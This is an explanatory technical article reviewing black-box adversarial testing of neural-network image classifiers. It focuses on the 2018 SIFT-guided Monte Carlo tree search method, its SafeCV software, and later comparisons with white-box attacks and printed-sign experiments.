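# Black-box safety testing of neural network image classifiers: the 2018 feature-guided method and what followed

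## What does a black-box safety test of an image classifier check?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits, or "red light", "green light" and "no traffic light". Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations. Training on labelled pictures sets the network's weights, the thousands or millions of adjustable numbers used in these operations. A good network can classify more than 99% of new handwritten digits correctly and still misclassify one of those correctly classified digits after a change that a person would hardly notice. The misclassified picture that results is called an adversarial example.

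In black-box safety testing, a tester searches for adversarial examples but can only send pictures to the network and read its answers. The tester cannot see the network's weights, structure or gradients (the derivatives that show how changing each input value would change the output), all of which are available in a white-box test. Each picture sent, together with the answer returned, is a query, and testers often work within a query budget. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) give the practical reasons in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks: services limit the rate of queries or charge for them, and an attacker may want to avoid suspicion. Much of this work comes from computer security, so researchers call these searches "attacks" even when the network's owner runs them to find faults.

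### What comes back from a query

The last step of a classifier produces one confidence score per class, usually scaled so that the scores add up to 1. In an example from *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016), a network with four classes returns scores of 0.25, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.45 for an image, so the network predicts class 4. A service may return all four scores, only the top k scores with their classes (for k = 2, class 4 at 0.45 and class 1 at 0.25), or only the label, "class 4".

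All three arrangements occur in practice. Suya and colleagues mention a face-recognition tool that returns only "match" or "mismatch", and Google's Cloud Vision service, which has tens of thousands of labels, so there is little reason to return a score for each. Scores for every class are more plausible when there are few classes.

Suppose a small change to the image lowers the winning score from 0.45 to 0.43 without changing the predicted class. A tester who receives scores can see that the change helped, keep it, and add another, while a tester who receives only the label sees "class 4" both times and can't tell which changes help until the class flips. Searches that use scores are called score-based attacks. Searches that use only the predicted class are called label-only attacks, though many papers call them "decision-based" or "hard-label". Top-k feedback gives more information than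 a label even at k = 1, because it includes the winning class's score.

A tester also has to decide what counts as a failure. An untargeted test counts any wrong class, while a targeted test counts only a chosen one, such as green for a red light. *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of black-box attacks (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), expresses both goals as a margin that the search must bring down to zero. For the untargeted test, the margin is the score of the true class minus the best other score, which is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20 in the example if class 4 is right. With class 2 as the target, the margin is the best score outside class 2 minus the score of class 2, or 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35. Every success in a targeted test is also a success in the untargeted one, but not the reverse, so targeted results are generally harder to get. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan set a stricter untargeted goal, which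 is to push the true class out of the top k, because image-recognition contests often give credit for any correct answer among the top few.

### How small is a slight change?

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32×32 pixels has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), or 3,072 values in total, commonly scaled from 0 to 1. In *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) call each position in the grid a pixel and each single value a dimension. The distinction matters when papers count changes to an image.

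Four distances are in common use. L0 counts how many values changed, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares (the Euclidean length), and L∞ is the largest single change. For example, turning one pixel from dull blue (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) to white (1, 1, 1) changes its values by 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The L0 distance is then 3, L1 is 1.8, L2 is about 1.08 (the square root of 1.16), and L∞ is 0.8. If every value in the image instead rises by 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, the L∞ distance is 8/255 (assuming no value hits the top of the scale).

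| Change to a 32×32 colour image | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel turned white | 1 pixel, or 3 dimensions | 1.8 | 1.08 | 0.8 |
| Every value raised by 8/255 | 1,024 pixels, or 3,072 dimensions | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |

The white pixel is by far the smaller change under L0, but it is about 25 times as large as the other change under L∞. The two are fairly close under L2, though one is a visible speck and the other a faint brightening. So saying that a network withstands "small" changes means little without specifying the distance. According to Zheng and colleagues, researchers use L2 and L∞ most. Ideally a distance would follow human perception, as Wicker and colleagues remark, but people use these four in practice.

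### The nearest failure, and why testing only bounds it

The maximum safe radius of a picture is the distance from it to its nearest adversarial example. For a network N and a correctly classified picture x, this is the smallest value of ‖x′ − x‖ over all pictures x′ for which N(x′) differs from N(x). Any smaller change leaves the class the same. The radius depends on the picture, the network and the distance measure. Wicker and colleagues framed their search as finding this nearest example.

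A tester who finds an adversarial example at an L2 distance of 1.08 knows that the radius, the distance to the nearest such example, is at most 1.08, but it could be much smaller. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues posed the search for the nearest example as an optimisation problem, in which the change to the image must be as small as possible while moving it into a chosen wrong class and keeping it a valid image. They described the exact solution as hard in general and used an approximation. Their procedure would find the true minimum if the network's loss function were convex (bowl-shaped), but it isn't, so the search can stop at an adversarial example when a nearer one exists elsewhere. Their procedure also used the network's gradients, which a black-box tester doesn't have.

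A search that finds no misclassified image does not prove that none exists within the allowed changes. If each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image may move up or down by at most eight brightness levels, there are roughly 17 to the power of 3,072 possible images, a number with about 3,780 digits. A million queries that all return the right class leave almost all of them untested.

Testing searches for failures, while verification tries to prove that none exist. A single failure found by testing shows that the network is unsafe for that picture at that distance. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) verifies a network by reducing the region around a picture to a finite set of changes and searching it exhaustively, layer by layer, with an automated solver. If the paper's assumptions about step size hold, the search will find a misclassification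 if there is one. An empty result therefore proves that there is none, but only within that region and for that family of changes.

The guarantee has a price. Huang and colleagues worked with the network's code and trained weights, which a black-box tester lacks, and exhaustive methods of the time struggled with size. Wicker and colleagues describe a rival verifier that could handle up to 300 units of the common "ReLU" type, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. By Huang and colleagues' count, even a small digit classifier has 21,632 units in its first layer. (Their own layer-by-layer search did run on much larger networks.)

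### What "safe" means here

Huang and colleagues define a network as safe for a given picture and region if it assigns every point in the region the same class as the picture. They needed this definition because image classification has no formal specification. Ideally the network would agree with a human observer, but nobody can write down what a human would say about every possible image. They instead assume that the region is small enough that all pictures in it look alike to a person, and require the network to give them all the same class.

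The definition does not require that answer to be right, so a network that returned "truck" for every picture would count as safe. Researchers avoid this problem by starting only from pictures that the network classifies correctly, which Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan call "good images". The size of the region also matters, because if it is so wide that the picture really does turn into something else, a change of class is not a fault.

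In most of this literature, "safety" means unchanged classification near a given picture, which is far from establishing the safety of a vehicle or a medical device. Huang and colleagues argue that the safety of a driving decision reduces to the correct behaviour of the machine-learning component, whose output, such as "stop sign", goes to a controller. That seems too quick, because a real controller would also rely on other sensors, as Wicker and colleagues concede, so a misread traffic light need not end in a crash. Conversely, a classifier whose answer is stable within 8/255 may still fail in ordinary weather. A gap in the clouds could plausibly brighten an image uniformly by 0.2, a change with an L2 length of about 11 on a 32×32 colour image, more than six times that of the faint brightening in the table.

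### The state of play before 2018

Attacks on classifiers predate today's neural networks. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) traces them to work from 2004 onwards, by Dalvi and colleagues among others, in which a few well-chosen edits to an email got it past a linear spam filter. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) extended these attacks to non-linear classifiers. It used the gradient of the classifier's score to lower that score step by step, while staying within a set distance of the starting sample. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) reports that this attack got malicious PDF files past a detector based on a linear support vector machine (an older kind of classifier) with fewer than ten added keywords.

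Biggio and colleagues also considered an attacker who does not have the trained classifier. This attacker collects similar data, has the classifier label it where possible, trains a surrogate model on it, and follows the surrogate's gradient instead. A surrogate is unreliable in regions where it had no training data, so Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulls the search towards regions where legitimate samples are common.

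Also in 2013, Szegedy and colleagues studied the problem in deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". On a small digit network with a test error of 1.64%, they cut accuracy on the training images to zero with changes of 0.058 per pixel. That figure is a root mean square, the L2 distance divided by the square root of the number of values, and corresponds to an L2 distance of about 1.6. The network still classified about half the digits correctly under random noise many times stronger, which left them hardly readable. Failures also carried over between networks, though unevenly. Adversarial examples made for one of two similar networks caused the other to misclassify 6.6% of images, and the rate was 20.3% in the reverse direction, while larger random noise caused no errors in either. Their plain linear classifiers failed too, which shows that the weakness is not limited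 to deep networks, a point that *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) stresses against the common reading.

A surrogate is useful to an outside tester because adversarial examples made on it can carry over to the target. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) built a surrogate using only the target's labels. They had the target label 150 digit images and trained the surrogate on them. They then made a new image from each old one by shifting its pixel values in the direction in which the surrogate's output was changing, had the target label the new images, and retrained the surrogate, for six rounds in all. Against a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, 84.24% of the adversarial examples they made on the surrogate also worked on the target. When they started instead with 100 digits drawn by hand on a laptop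 trackpad, the set grew to 6,400 images and the rate was 78.72%.

Those rates come from shifts of 0.3 per pixel, almost ten times the 8/255 of the worked example, although Papernot and colleagues maintain that people can still read the digits. MetaMind had also trained the target network for them, on a standard set of digits that they uploaded. They supplied the training data for the Google model too, which they attacked with a rate of 88.94%. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that customers train this Google service on their own data, unlike Google's ready-made image recogniser. Still, the attack did not use the training data, and the hand-drawn run shows that it did not depend on a sample from the same source.

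Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan searched for failures without using a surrogate model. Their simplest search picks pixels at random, one at a time, sets each to an extreme value and checks whether the label changes. On CIFAR10, a standard set of 32×32 colour images, almost 80% of randomly chosen pixels were enough to change the class at the strongest setting. Szegedy and colleagues had found random sampling around a picture a poor way to find failures, but they added faint noise to the whole image rather than making a large change to a single pixel. The strongest settings could also push a pixel outside the range of values allowed in a valid image, so the 80% overstates what is possible with a real picture. A second version of the search keeps its changes within the valid range. It uses the score of the true class to find the pixels that matter most, changes them, and then looks at their neighbours.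 On the large photographs of the ImageNet collection, it altered about 0.5% of the pixels on average.

Wicker and colleagues objected that surrogates require sampling the target on a massive scale. How much this matters depends on how many pictures the tester wants to try. The hand-drawn run needed its 6,400 labelled images only once, and the surrogate could then produce adversarial examples for any number of digits. The random pixel search used up to half as many queries as an image has pixels, or 392 for a 28×28 digit. At that limit, 6,400 queries cover sixteen pictures. A direct search therefore benefits greatly from trying the right pixels early, and the 2018 method uses the image's visual features to guide its search.

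## How did the 2018 feature-guided method search for failures?

Before querying the network, Wicker and colleagues' method finds the visually prominent spots in the image and maps where to change pixels first. It then treats the search as a game in which each turn changes pixels near one of those spots. It explores the game with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many random continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones.

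A 224×224 photograph has about 50,000 pixels but far fewer prominent features, so choosing a feature first leaves far fewer options for each early decision. Wicker and colleagues also regard such features as a reasonable stand-in for human perception. They reason that if any visual system misidentifies an object, the basic structure of the picture must have played a large part, so a tester should disturb that structure first.

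"Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks" also argues against following gradients. Earlier work had found that the gradients of different networks point in unrelated directions, yet some adversarial examples work on several networks. The paper infers that such examples depend more on the image than on any one network. That inference looks weak, because Papernot and colleagues computed their adversarial examples from a surrogate model's derivatives, and most of them still worked on the target. But a black-box tester always has the image, so it is a natural source of guidance.

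### From features to a map

The features come from the Scale-Invariant Feature Transform (SIFT), which David Lowe introduced in 1999 for recognising objects without neural networks. SIFT uses only the image, not the network being tested. It blurs the image by increasing amounts and subtracts the blurred copies from one another, which leaves spots that are lighter or darker than their surroundings at a particular scale. It then halves the resolution and repeats the process to catch larger spots. A pixel becomes a keypoint if its value is higher than all its neighbours or lower than all of them, both at its own level of blur and at the adjacent levels. According to *Verification of Deep Learning Systems* (Huang, 2017), shifting, rescaling or rotating the image does not affect SIFT, and changes in lighting affect it only partly.

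The method records a position (x, y), a size s and a response strength r for each keypoint. Wicker and colleagues describe r as a measure of how persistently the keypoint appears across resolutions and levels of blur.

Keypoints alone would leave many pixels out. The method therefore spreads each one into a Gaussian, a bell-shaped hill of probability with its peak at the keypoint. For a pixel at (u, v), the hill of keypoint i is the product of a horizontal and a vertical part:

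gᵢ(u) = exp(−(u − xᵢ)² / 2sᵢ²) / √(2πsᵢ²)

hᵢ(v) = exp(−(v − yᵢ)² / 2sᵢ²) / √(2πsᵢ²)

Wicker and colleagues call s the variance, but the formula squares it, so it acts as the standard deviation (the width of the hill). Each hill then receives a weight equal to its keypoint's share of the total response, φᵢ = rᵢ / (r₁ + … + rₖ), where k is the number of keypoints. Adding up the weighted hills gives what statisticians call a Gaussian mixture:

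M(u, v) = φ₁·g₁(u)·h₁(v) + … + φₖ·gₖ(u)·hₖ(v)

For example, a 28×28 digit image might have two keypoints of size 2, one at (8, 8) with response 0.03 and one at (20, 20) with response 0.01. Their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so on average three out of four pixels drawn from this map come from the Gaussian around the first keypoint. A pixel two steps to the side of a keypoint is about 61% as likely to be drawn as the keypoint itself, and a pixel four steps away is about 14% as likely. Every pixel in the image has some chance of selection because a Gaussian never reaches zero.

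Wicker and colleagues print a product over the keypoints, in both the preprint and the published version, where this formula has a sum. Multiplying the two hills in the example would give a single hill centred on (14, 14), where there is no feature. The weights would only rescale that hill, so a strong keypoint would count no more than a weak one. The product is almost certainly a misprint, since the appendix describes drawing a keypoint according to its weight and then a pixel from that keypoint's own Gaussian, which samples from the sum.

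The search treats the SIFT-based map as a first guess and adjusts it using the network's outputs, so it does not assume that the network relies on the same parts of an image that SIFT detects. "Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks" also suggests that the method could work on other kinds of data if the tester divides the input into groups of values to replace the keypoints. The search could then start from a random map and would still learn which groups matter, but more slowly.

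### The game and its reward

A play begins with the original image. Player I picks a keypoint, then Player II picks a set of pixels and a direction, plus or minus. The method adds a fixed amount τ to all the colour values of those pixels or subtracts it, keeping them within the valid range. Player I then picks again, starting from the changed image. The play ends when the network assigns the image to a wrong class (in a targeted test, the chosen one) or when the image is further from the original than a distance d that the tester set in advance.

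At the end of a play, the reward is 1 divided by the distance between the final image and the original. If distance is the number of changed pixels, a failure that changes two pixels gives a reward of 1/2, and one that changes five gives 1/5. Player I tries to maximize the reward, which means finding the failure nearest the original. The preprint's first definition of distance also had a term comparing the feature maps of the two images, but Wicker and colleagues left it out of their comparison with other attacks and dropped it from the published version.

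Player II can be cooperative, adversarial or random. Suppose that, after player I picks a keypoint, player II has two possible answers, one leading to a two-pixel failure and the other to a five-pixel failure. A cooperative player II chooses the first, making the keypoint worth 1/2, while an adversarial one chooses the second, making it worth 1/5. The random player, which Wicker and colleagues call "nature", may choose either. If both answers are equally likely, the keypoint is worth the average reward, 0.35. The cooperative and adversarial results give a range of distances, here from two pixels to five, and Wicker and colleagues place the random player's result within it.

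Only the cooperative version of the game looks for the nearest adversarial example, and it amounts to a single search with each decision split into two steps. The formal rules let player II pick any pixels, not just those near the chosen keypoint, so a cooperative player II can make up for a poor choice by player I. The features affect how soon the search finds a good failure, but not which failure is best.

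Oddly, the formal definition also gives a reward of 1/distance to a play that leaves the permitted region without finding a failure. With a limit of ten pixels, a play that ends at the eleventh without a failure still receives 1/11. Any failure within the limit receives more, at least 1/10, but rewarding misses narrows the gap, and the search relies on average rewards. Suppose one keypoint leads to a two-pixel failure in one random play out of twenty and to an 11-pixel miss in the rest. Its average reward is about 0.11. A keypoint that leads to an eight-pixel failure every time averages 0.125 and looks better at first, although the other keypoint leads to the nearest failure.

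### Why the method samples the tree

The possible plays form a tree. The original image is the root, and each level down contains images with one more change. Wicker and colleagues prove that player I can play optimally without randomness or memory of earlier moves, because the current image contains all the relevant information. A computer could therefore solve the game in time polynomial in the size of the tree, but the tree is too large for this to be practical.

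"Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks" estimates the number of positions in the game as the number of input values raised to the power of the number of moves in the longest play. For small images, such as those in MNIST and CIFAR10, this is roughly 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰. For ImageNet photographs it is about 50,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁷⁰. Even that assumes plays of at most 100 moves, and the misclassified photographs shown in the paper took at least 113 pixel changes. Exact methods for solving such games, including linear programming and value iteration, are infeasible at this size.

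Monte Carlo tree search builds only a small part of the tree. For each position it has visited, it stores the number of plays that passed through that position and their total reward. Each round has four steps.

The first step is selection. Starting at the root, the search moves down through the positions it already knows, each time choosing the child with the highest upper confidence bound:

average reward of the child + √(2 ln n / nⱼ)

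Here n is the number of plays through the parent and nⱼ the number through the child. Suppose the parent has had 20 plays, 15 through child A with an average reward of 0.30 and 5 through child B with an average of 0.20. The second term is 0.63 for A and 1.09 for B, so the totals are 0.93 and 1.29 and the search picks B. B has the higher total despite its lower average because it has had fewer plays. As plays through B accumulate, its second term shrinks and its average reward counts for more.

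When selection reaches a position the search has not yet explored from, expansion adds new positions, called children, below it. In the pseudocode, Wicker and colleagues add all the children and try each once, while in the appendix they draw a single new child according to the map's weights. The choice affects the number of queries, because a 28×28 digit has 784 pixels with two directions each, giving up to 1,568 children if every move changes one pixel.

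Simulation then plays the game to its end from the new position, using random moves drawn from the original feature map. The search does not store the intermediate positions, but it must query the network for the class after each change to check whether the play is over. A play with fourteen changes can therefore require fourteen queries to produce a single reward.

In the last step, backpropagation, the search adds this reward to the total of every position on the path back to the root and raises their play counts by one. This step shares its name with the training procedure for neural networks but involves no gradients. If the network's output shows that a position led to a near failure, that position's average rises, and later rounds are more likely to pass through it. After a set time or number of rounds, the search makes the root's child with the highest average reward the new root and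 continues from there.

The upper confidence bound works much better for short plays than for long ones. If one child of a position always leads to a failure at two pixels and the other at five, their rewards are 0.5 and 0.2, and the search visits the better child twice as often after about 16 plays. If the failures are at 100 and 200 pixels instead, the rewards are 0.01 and 0.005. The exploration bonus is then much larger than the difference between them, and the search needs about 250,000 plays to reach the same two-to-one split. With these rewards, the tree search therefore learns quickly on images that fail after a few pixel changes but very slowly on large photographs, where most of the guidance has to come from the initial feature map.

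### When the search stops

Given enough time, the search would explore the whole tree and find the best play. The theorems on safety guarantees depend on completing that search. Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that this may take very long, so in practice the program stops after ⌈1/ε⌉ rounds in a row without finding a nearer adversarial example than the nearest so far. Here ε is a small number and the brackets mean rounding up, so ε = 0.1 gives 10 rounds.

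They call this "1/ε-convergence", where ε sets how long the search continues without finding a nearer failure before it stops. It doesn't measure how close the result is to the best answer. If each round has a 5% chance of finding a nearer failure, ten rounds in a row will all miss about 60% of the time, and twenty rounds about 36% of the time. A tester who stops by this rule therefore has only an upper bound on the maximum safe radius.

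### What the experiments ran

The experiments used a much simpler game than the general definition allows. Player II was always cooperative, and each move changed one pixel. Wicker and colleagues set the pixel to its maximum or minimum valid value instead of changing it by the small step τ. In a colour image, each move changed all three colour values together, turning the pixel white or black.

These settings fit the L0 distance and say little about the faint changes to the whole image that L2 and L∞ tests usually explore.

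In the simulations, player I chose keypoints at random, with probability proportional to their response strength. Player II acted as "nature", choosing pixels from the feature map and a random direction. Player II cooperated only in the step that selected which of the explored moves to keep.

For the comparison with other attacks, Wicker and colleagues list a limit of 20 seconds on the whole procedure and 60 seconds on each move. Under their pseudocode, the search would run for 60 seconds, commit to one move and stop. If they swapped the two figures by mistake, it would commit to three moves in 60 seconds. The adversarial examples for digits had 14.1 changed pixels on average, so most of those changes must come from further down the tree or from the random simulations, with the program keeping the best failure it found. The quality of the simulations, and so of the feature map, therefore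 matters more than one would expect from the description of the game.

The public software also differs from the paper. Wicker and colleagues released it as a Python package called *SafeCV*. According to piwheels' *SafeCV* (2017), the package first came out on 14 October 2017 and reached version 0.0.3 in January 2018. PyPI's *SafeCV* page still lists that version as the latest. The documentation covers two searches, a single random play and the full tree search, and describes the two-player game for MNIST and CIFAR10 as coming "later".

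Several of *SafeCV*'s settings have no counterpart in the paper's algorithm. The user can choose how many pixels to change per step, and changing more uses fewer queries but tends to produce failures with larger changes to the image. A single constant sets the width of every hill in the feature map, whereas the paper's formula uses each keypoint's own size. *SafeCV* also enlarges images smaller than 50×50 pixels before building the map, presumably because SIFT finds too little in such small images.

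*SafeCV* also has a backtracking setting for how many pixels to remove at a time, probably to trim failures after the search has found them. Trimming can matter a great deal. In the appendix, Wicker and colleagues show targeted failures on a photograph from single simulations without refinement, and these took between 572 and 2,553 pixel changes. Anyone repeating the experiments would need working code and an exact description of the trimming. A user who later published a corrected copy of *SafeCV* reports that the original had many errors and didn't run.

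### Does the search need confidence scores?

The search Wicker and colleagues define uses only the predicted class, although they define a network as returning a confidence for every class. The search checks the predicted class to decide whether a play is over, and it computes the reward from the original and altered images alone. A change that only lowers the winning class's confidence therefore earns nothing by itself. Because single changes give no such feedback, the search compares complete plays. A play that changes the class after five pixels is better than one that does so after ten, and a tester can see this from the labels.

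In the appendix, Wicker and colleagues write that they reweight the features according to the "impact" of a change on the network, which could mean a drop in confidence. Their step-by-step account of the tree search resolves this ambiguity for the method as described, since it feeds only the reward back into the tree.

*SafeCV* requires the user to supply a prediction function that returns both a class and a probability, although the method needs only the class. The program reports the probability for the best adversarial example along with the number of changes. Reporting the probability does not affect the search, and the documentation does not mention any search step that uses it. If the code did use the probability to choose pixels, the published results would come from a score-based attack.

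The 2018 method is, by its definition, a label-only attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount.

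## What did the 2018 experiments show, and do they hold up?

Wicker and colleagues claim that their search is competitive with the best white-box attacks. Their main evidence comes from tests on 1,000 randomly chosen images from each of two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR10. They ran the search for about a minute per image and averaged the L0 distances between the originals and the misclassified images it found. A lower average means the search needed fewer changes.

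They compared this average with those of two white-box attacks. The L0 attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) starts by letting every pixel change. It finds a misclassified image, locks the pixel that contributed least, and repeats until it can no longer cause a misclassification. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA; Papernot and others, 2015) starts with the unchanged image and changes pixels two at a time, using gradients to pick the pair that most favours the wrong class. JSMA-F takes its gradients from the network's final confidence scores, and JSMA-Z takes them from the raw scores just before those.

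| Mean L0 distance | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| The 2018 game | 14.1 | 9 |
| JSMA-F | 17 | 25 |
| JSMA-Z | 20 | 20 |

On these figures, the game needs fewer changes than both versions of JSMA but roughly 1.6 times as many as Carlini-Wagner. That would be a good result for a search that uses only labels.

### Copied figures and mixed units

Wicker and colleagues ran only their own search. They copied the figures for the other attacks from a paper by Carlini and Wagner, who had run those attacks on different networks. The main text of the 2018 paper describes an MNIST network with two convolutional layers (layers that scan the image with small filters), while Carlini and Wagner's had four. Carlini and Wagner warn that results on different models are not directly comparable.

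The two papers also seem to differ in how they treat images that the network already misclassifies. Carlini and Wagner ran their attacks on the first 1,000 test images, and they note that with an 80% accurate classifier the easiest attack needs no change in 20% of cases. Their CIFAR10 network was 80% accurate, so about 200 of the distances behind their average were presumably zero. Without them, the average would rise from 5.9 (the figure in their table, which Wicker and colleagues print as 5.8) to about 7.4. The game counts a failure only when the network's prediction changes from its original class, whether or not that class was correct, so its average includes no such zeros and the comparison was unfair to it in this respect.

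A bigger problem is that the figures use different units. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner counted changed pixels, while the other figures count changed dimensions, according to a footnote in the 2018 paper. A changed pixel has between one and three changed dimensions, so the footnote gives the Carlini-Wagner figure for CIFAR10 as between 5.8 and 17.4 dimensions. The game's figure of 9 falls inside that range, so it is unclear which attack did better.

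The game's figure of 9 was more likely a count of pixels than of dimensions. The game always changes whole pixels, so 9 dimensions would be about 3 pixels, well below Carlini-Wagner's 5.8, yet Wicker and colleagues write that their method cannot beat Carlini-Wagner. MNIST doesn't have this ambiguity because its images are grey, with one value per pixel.

### The same tools on the same networks

The same group ran a fairer test in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2018). They ran six tools on one MNIST network and one CIFAR10 network, allowed up to ten minutes per image, and measured distance by the number of pixels changed. From the first 1,000 test images of each set, they kept only those that the network classified correctly, because some tools record a misclassified image as a distance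 of zero and others don't.

Their new tool, DeepGame, mainly computes upper and lower bounds on the maximum safe radius, but it also produces adversarial examples. The table gives mean distances, with standard deviations after the ± sign, and mean running times.

| Tool | MNIST, pixels | CIFAR10, pixels | MNIST, seconds | CIFAR10, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 ± 2.48 | 2.86 ± 1.97 | 4.06 | 5.12 |
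| Carlini-Wagner | 7.07 ± 4.91 | 3.52 ± 2.67 | 17.06 | 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 ± 6.15 | 2.62 ± 2.55 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 13.02 ± 5.34 | 3.52 ± 2.23 | 180.79 | 157.72 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 ± 17.77 | 9.19 ± 9.42 | 12.37 | 26.31 |
| JSMA | 33.86 ± 22.07 | 19.61 ± 20.94 | 3.16 | 0.79 |

SafeCV, the software released with the 2018 paper, changed about four times as many pixels as Carlini-Wagner on MNIST and 2.6 times as many on CIFAR10. Its average on MNIST was twice the 14.1 pixels reported in the 2018 paper. It still changed fewer pixels than JSMA, slightly fewer on MNIST and less than half as many on CIFAR10, so that part of the 2018 comparison holds.

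The speed claims hold up less well. Wicker and colleagues, citing Carlini and Wagner, wrote that JSMA needs several minutes per image and that Carlini-Wagner is ten times slower. But Carlini and Wagner say that no attack they tested takes longer than a few minutes. They also say that their L0 attack is two to ten times slower than their own version of JSMA, which they had made 50 times faster. On the common networks, JSMA took about three seconds on MNIST and less than one second on CIFAR10. SafeCV was slower than JSMA on both and slower than Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR10.

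The 2018 paper gives no standard deviations, which matter because results vary widely between images. For SafeCV on CIFAR10, the standard deviation of the number of pixels changed is larger than the mean, although every image needs at least one change. A minority of images must therefore have needed far more than nine changes, while most needed fewer. Running times vary even more, averaging 26 seconds with a standard deviation of 78. The median and the worst cases would be more useful than the average to a tester planning to check a few hundred images.

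DeepGame beat Carlini-Wagner without using SIFT, so its win does not vindicate the feature-guided game. It instead grouped pixels by how strongly the network's output depends on them, which Wu and colleagues call a "grey-box" method. It also replaced Monte Carlo tree search with a version of A*, which always continues from the image with the lowest sum of distance so far and estimated distance to a failure. That estimate uses the gap between the network's confidence scores, so the search needs those scores, not just labels.

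The settings may also have favored DeepGame. Wu and colleagues capped the Carlini-Wagner attack at 100 iterations. Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 steps when they tuned the underlying L2 attack, and found that 1,000 came close to the best result in 92% of cases. DeepGame's search stopped at a distance of 30, and Wu and colleagues averaged only over the adversarial examples that the tools produced, without giving success rates. Any image that DeepGame failed to break within 30 changes would therefore have dropped out of its average instead of raising it.

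SafeCV may also have been at a disadvantage on CIFAR10. Judging by its name, the "white_manipulation" setting used there only turned pixels white, whereas the 2018 experiments could also turn them black. This probably doesn't explain the MNIST result, which used a different setting and showed a wider gap between SafeCV and Carlini-Wagner.

The DLV row gives results for the software behind Huang and colleagues' layer-by-layer verifier. Its settings include a mode called "sift_twoPlayer" and time limits for a Monte Carlo tree search. The mode's name suggests that this row shows a SIFT-guided game in a different program from SafeCV. Its 13.02 pixels on MNIST are close to the 2018 paper's 14.1. On CIFAR10, it ties with Carlini-Wagner at 3.52 pixels, or about 10.6 dimensions, not far from the 2018 figure of 9. So the original numbers may be sound, and SafeCV may be a poor implementation of the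 method. On MNIST, however, DLV took about three minutes per digit and changed nearly twice as many pixels as Carlini-Wagner.

The method also appears to need more changed pixels than a white-box attack on large photographs. Wicker and colleagues show four misclassifications by VGG16, a standard ImageNet network, which took between 113 and 287 changed pixels. Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attack changed an average of 48 pixels over 1,000 ImageNet images on another network, Inception v3. With only four examples and different networks, this comparison can't establish the size of the gap, but it gives no reason to expect equal performance on photographs. The claim that the method matches white-box attacks doesn't hold up, except perhaps on CIFAR10 if the tester can wait ten times as long.

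### The printed photograph

All of these tests fed altered files straight into the network. A camera on a car, however, records a physical object from a changing distance and angle. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* that adversarial changes stop working under these conditions. They altered cropped photographs of stop signs to fool YOLO, a detector that finds and labels the objects in a scene. They then printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres.

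The strongest observed effect on the YOLO detector was at close range. At 0.5 metres, it recognised 29% of the altered signs, compared with 65% of the unaltered prints. At 1.5 metres the figures were 27% and 28%, so the attack had almost no effect. The experimenters also fixed large printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. In one run, YOLO mistook the altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the rest, so a car that took a majority vote over successive frames would still have stopped.

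Lu and colleagues' evidence was weaker than their paper's title suggests. YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered prints at 1.5 metres, so an attack could cause few additional misses at that distance. One attack, aimed at a separate traffic-sign classifier, worked better from further away, where YOLO recognised 7% of the altered prints and 30% of the unaltered ones. Lu and colleagues suggest that the attack's coarser pattern was easier to make out from a distance. They tested the effect of angle only briefly. But they were more careful than their critics suggest, since they wrote that adversarial examples might be reduced to a "curiosity" only if nobody could build ones that work under most viewing conditions.

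Wicker and colleagues responded by photographing a few traffic lights in Oxford and running their search against YOLO. They then printed one of the altered images and photographed the print at several angles and scales. YOLO labelled the unaltered lights correctly, but it labelled the altered ones as ovens, microwaves or television screens, and one as a pizza. They concluded that their examples "defeat these claims", because SIFT features are unaffected by scale and rotation.

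One example is enough to refute the claim that no altered image is still misclassified when the view changes, but it does not show how often this happens. Wicker and colleagues do not report the distances, the number of photographs or a failure rate, and they did not repeat the drive towards a sign. They also printed a whole altered photograph rather than altering a traffic light in the street.

The explanation based on SIFT is also weak. Even if SIFT finds the same keypoints from every angle, a neural network may not make the same mistake from every angle. A simpler explanation is that the search turns pixels fully white, and strong marks survive printing better than faint noise, much as the coarser pattern did for Lu and colleagues. Showing that SIFT helped would require comparing this print with one whose equally bright pixels were chosen without SIFT.

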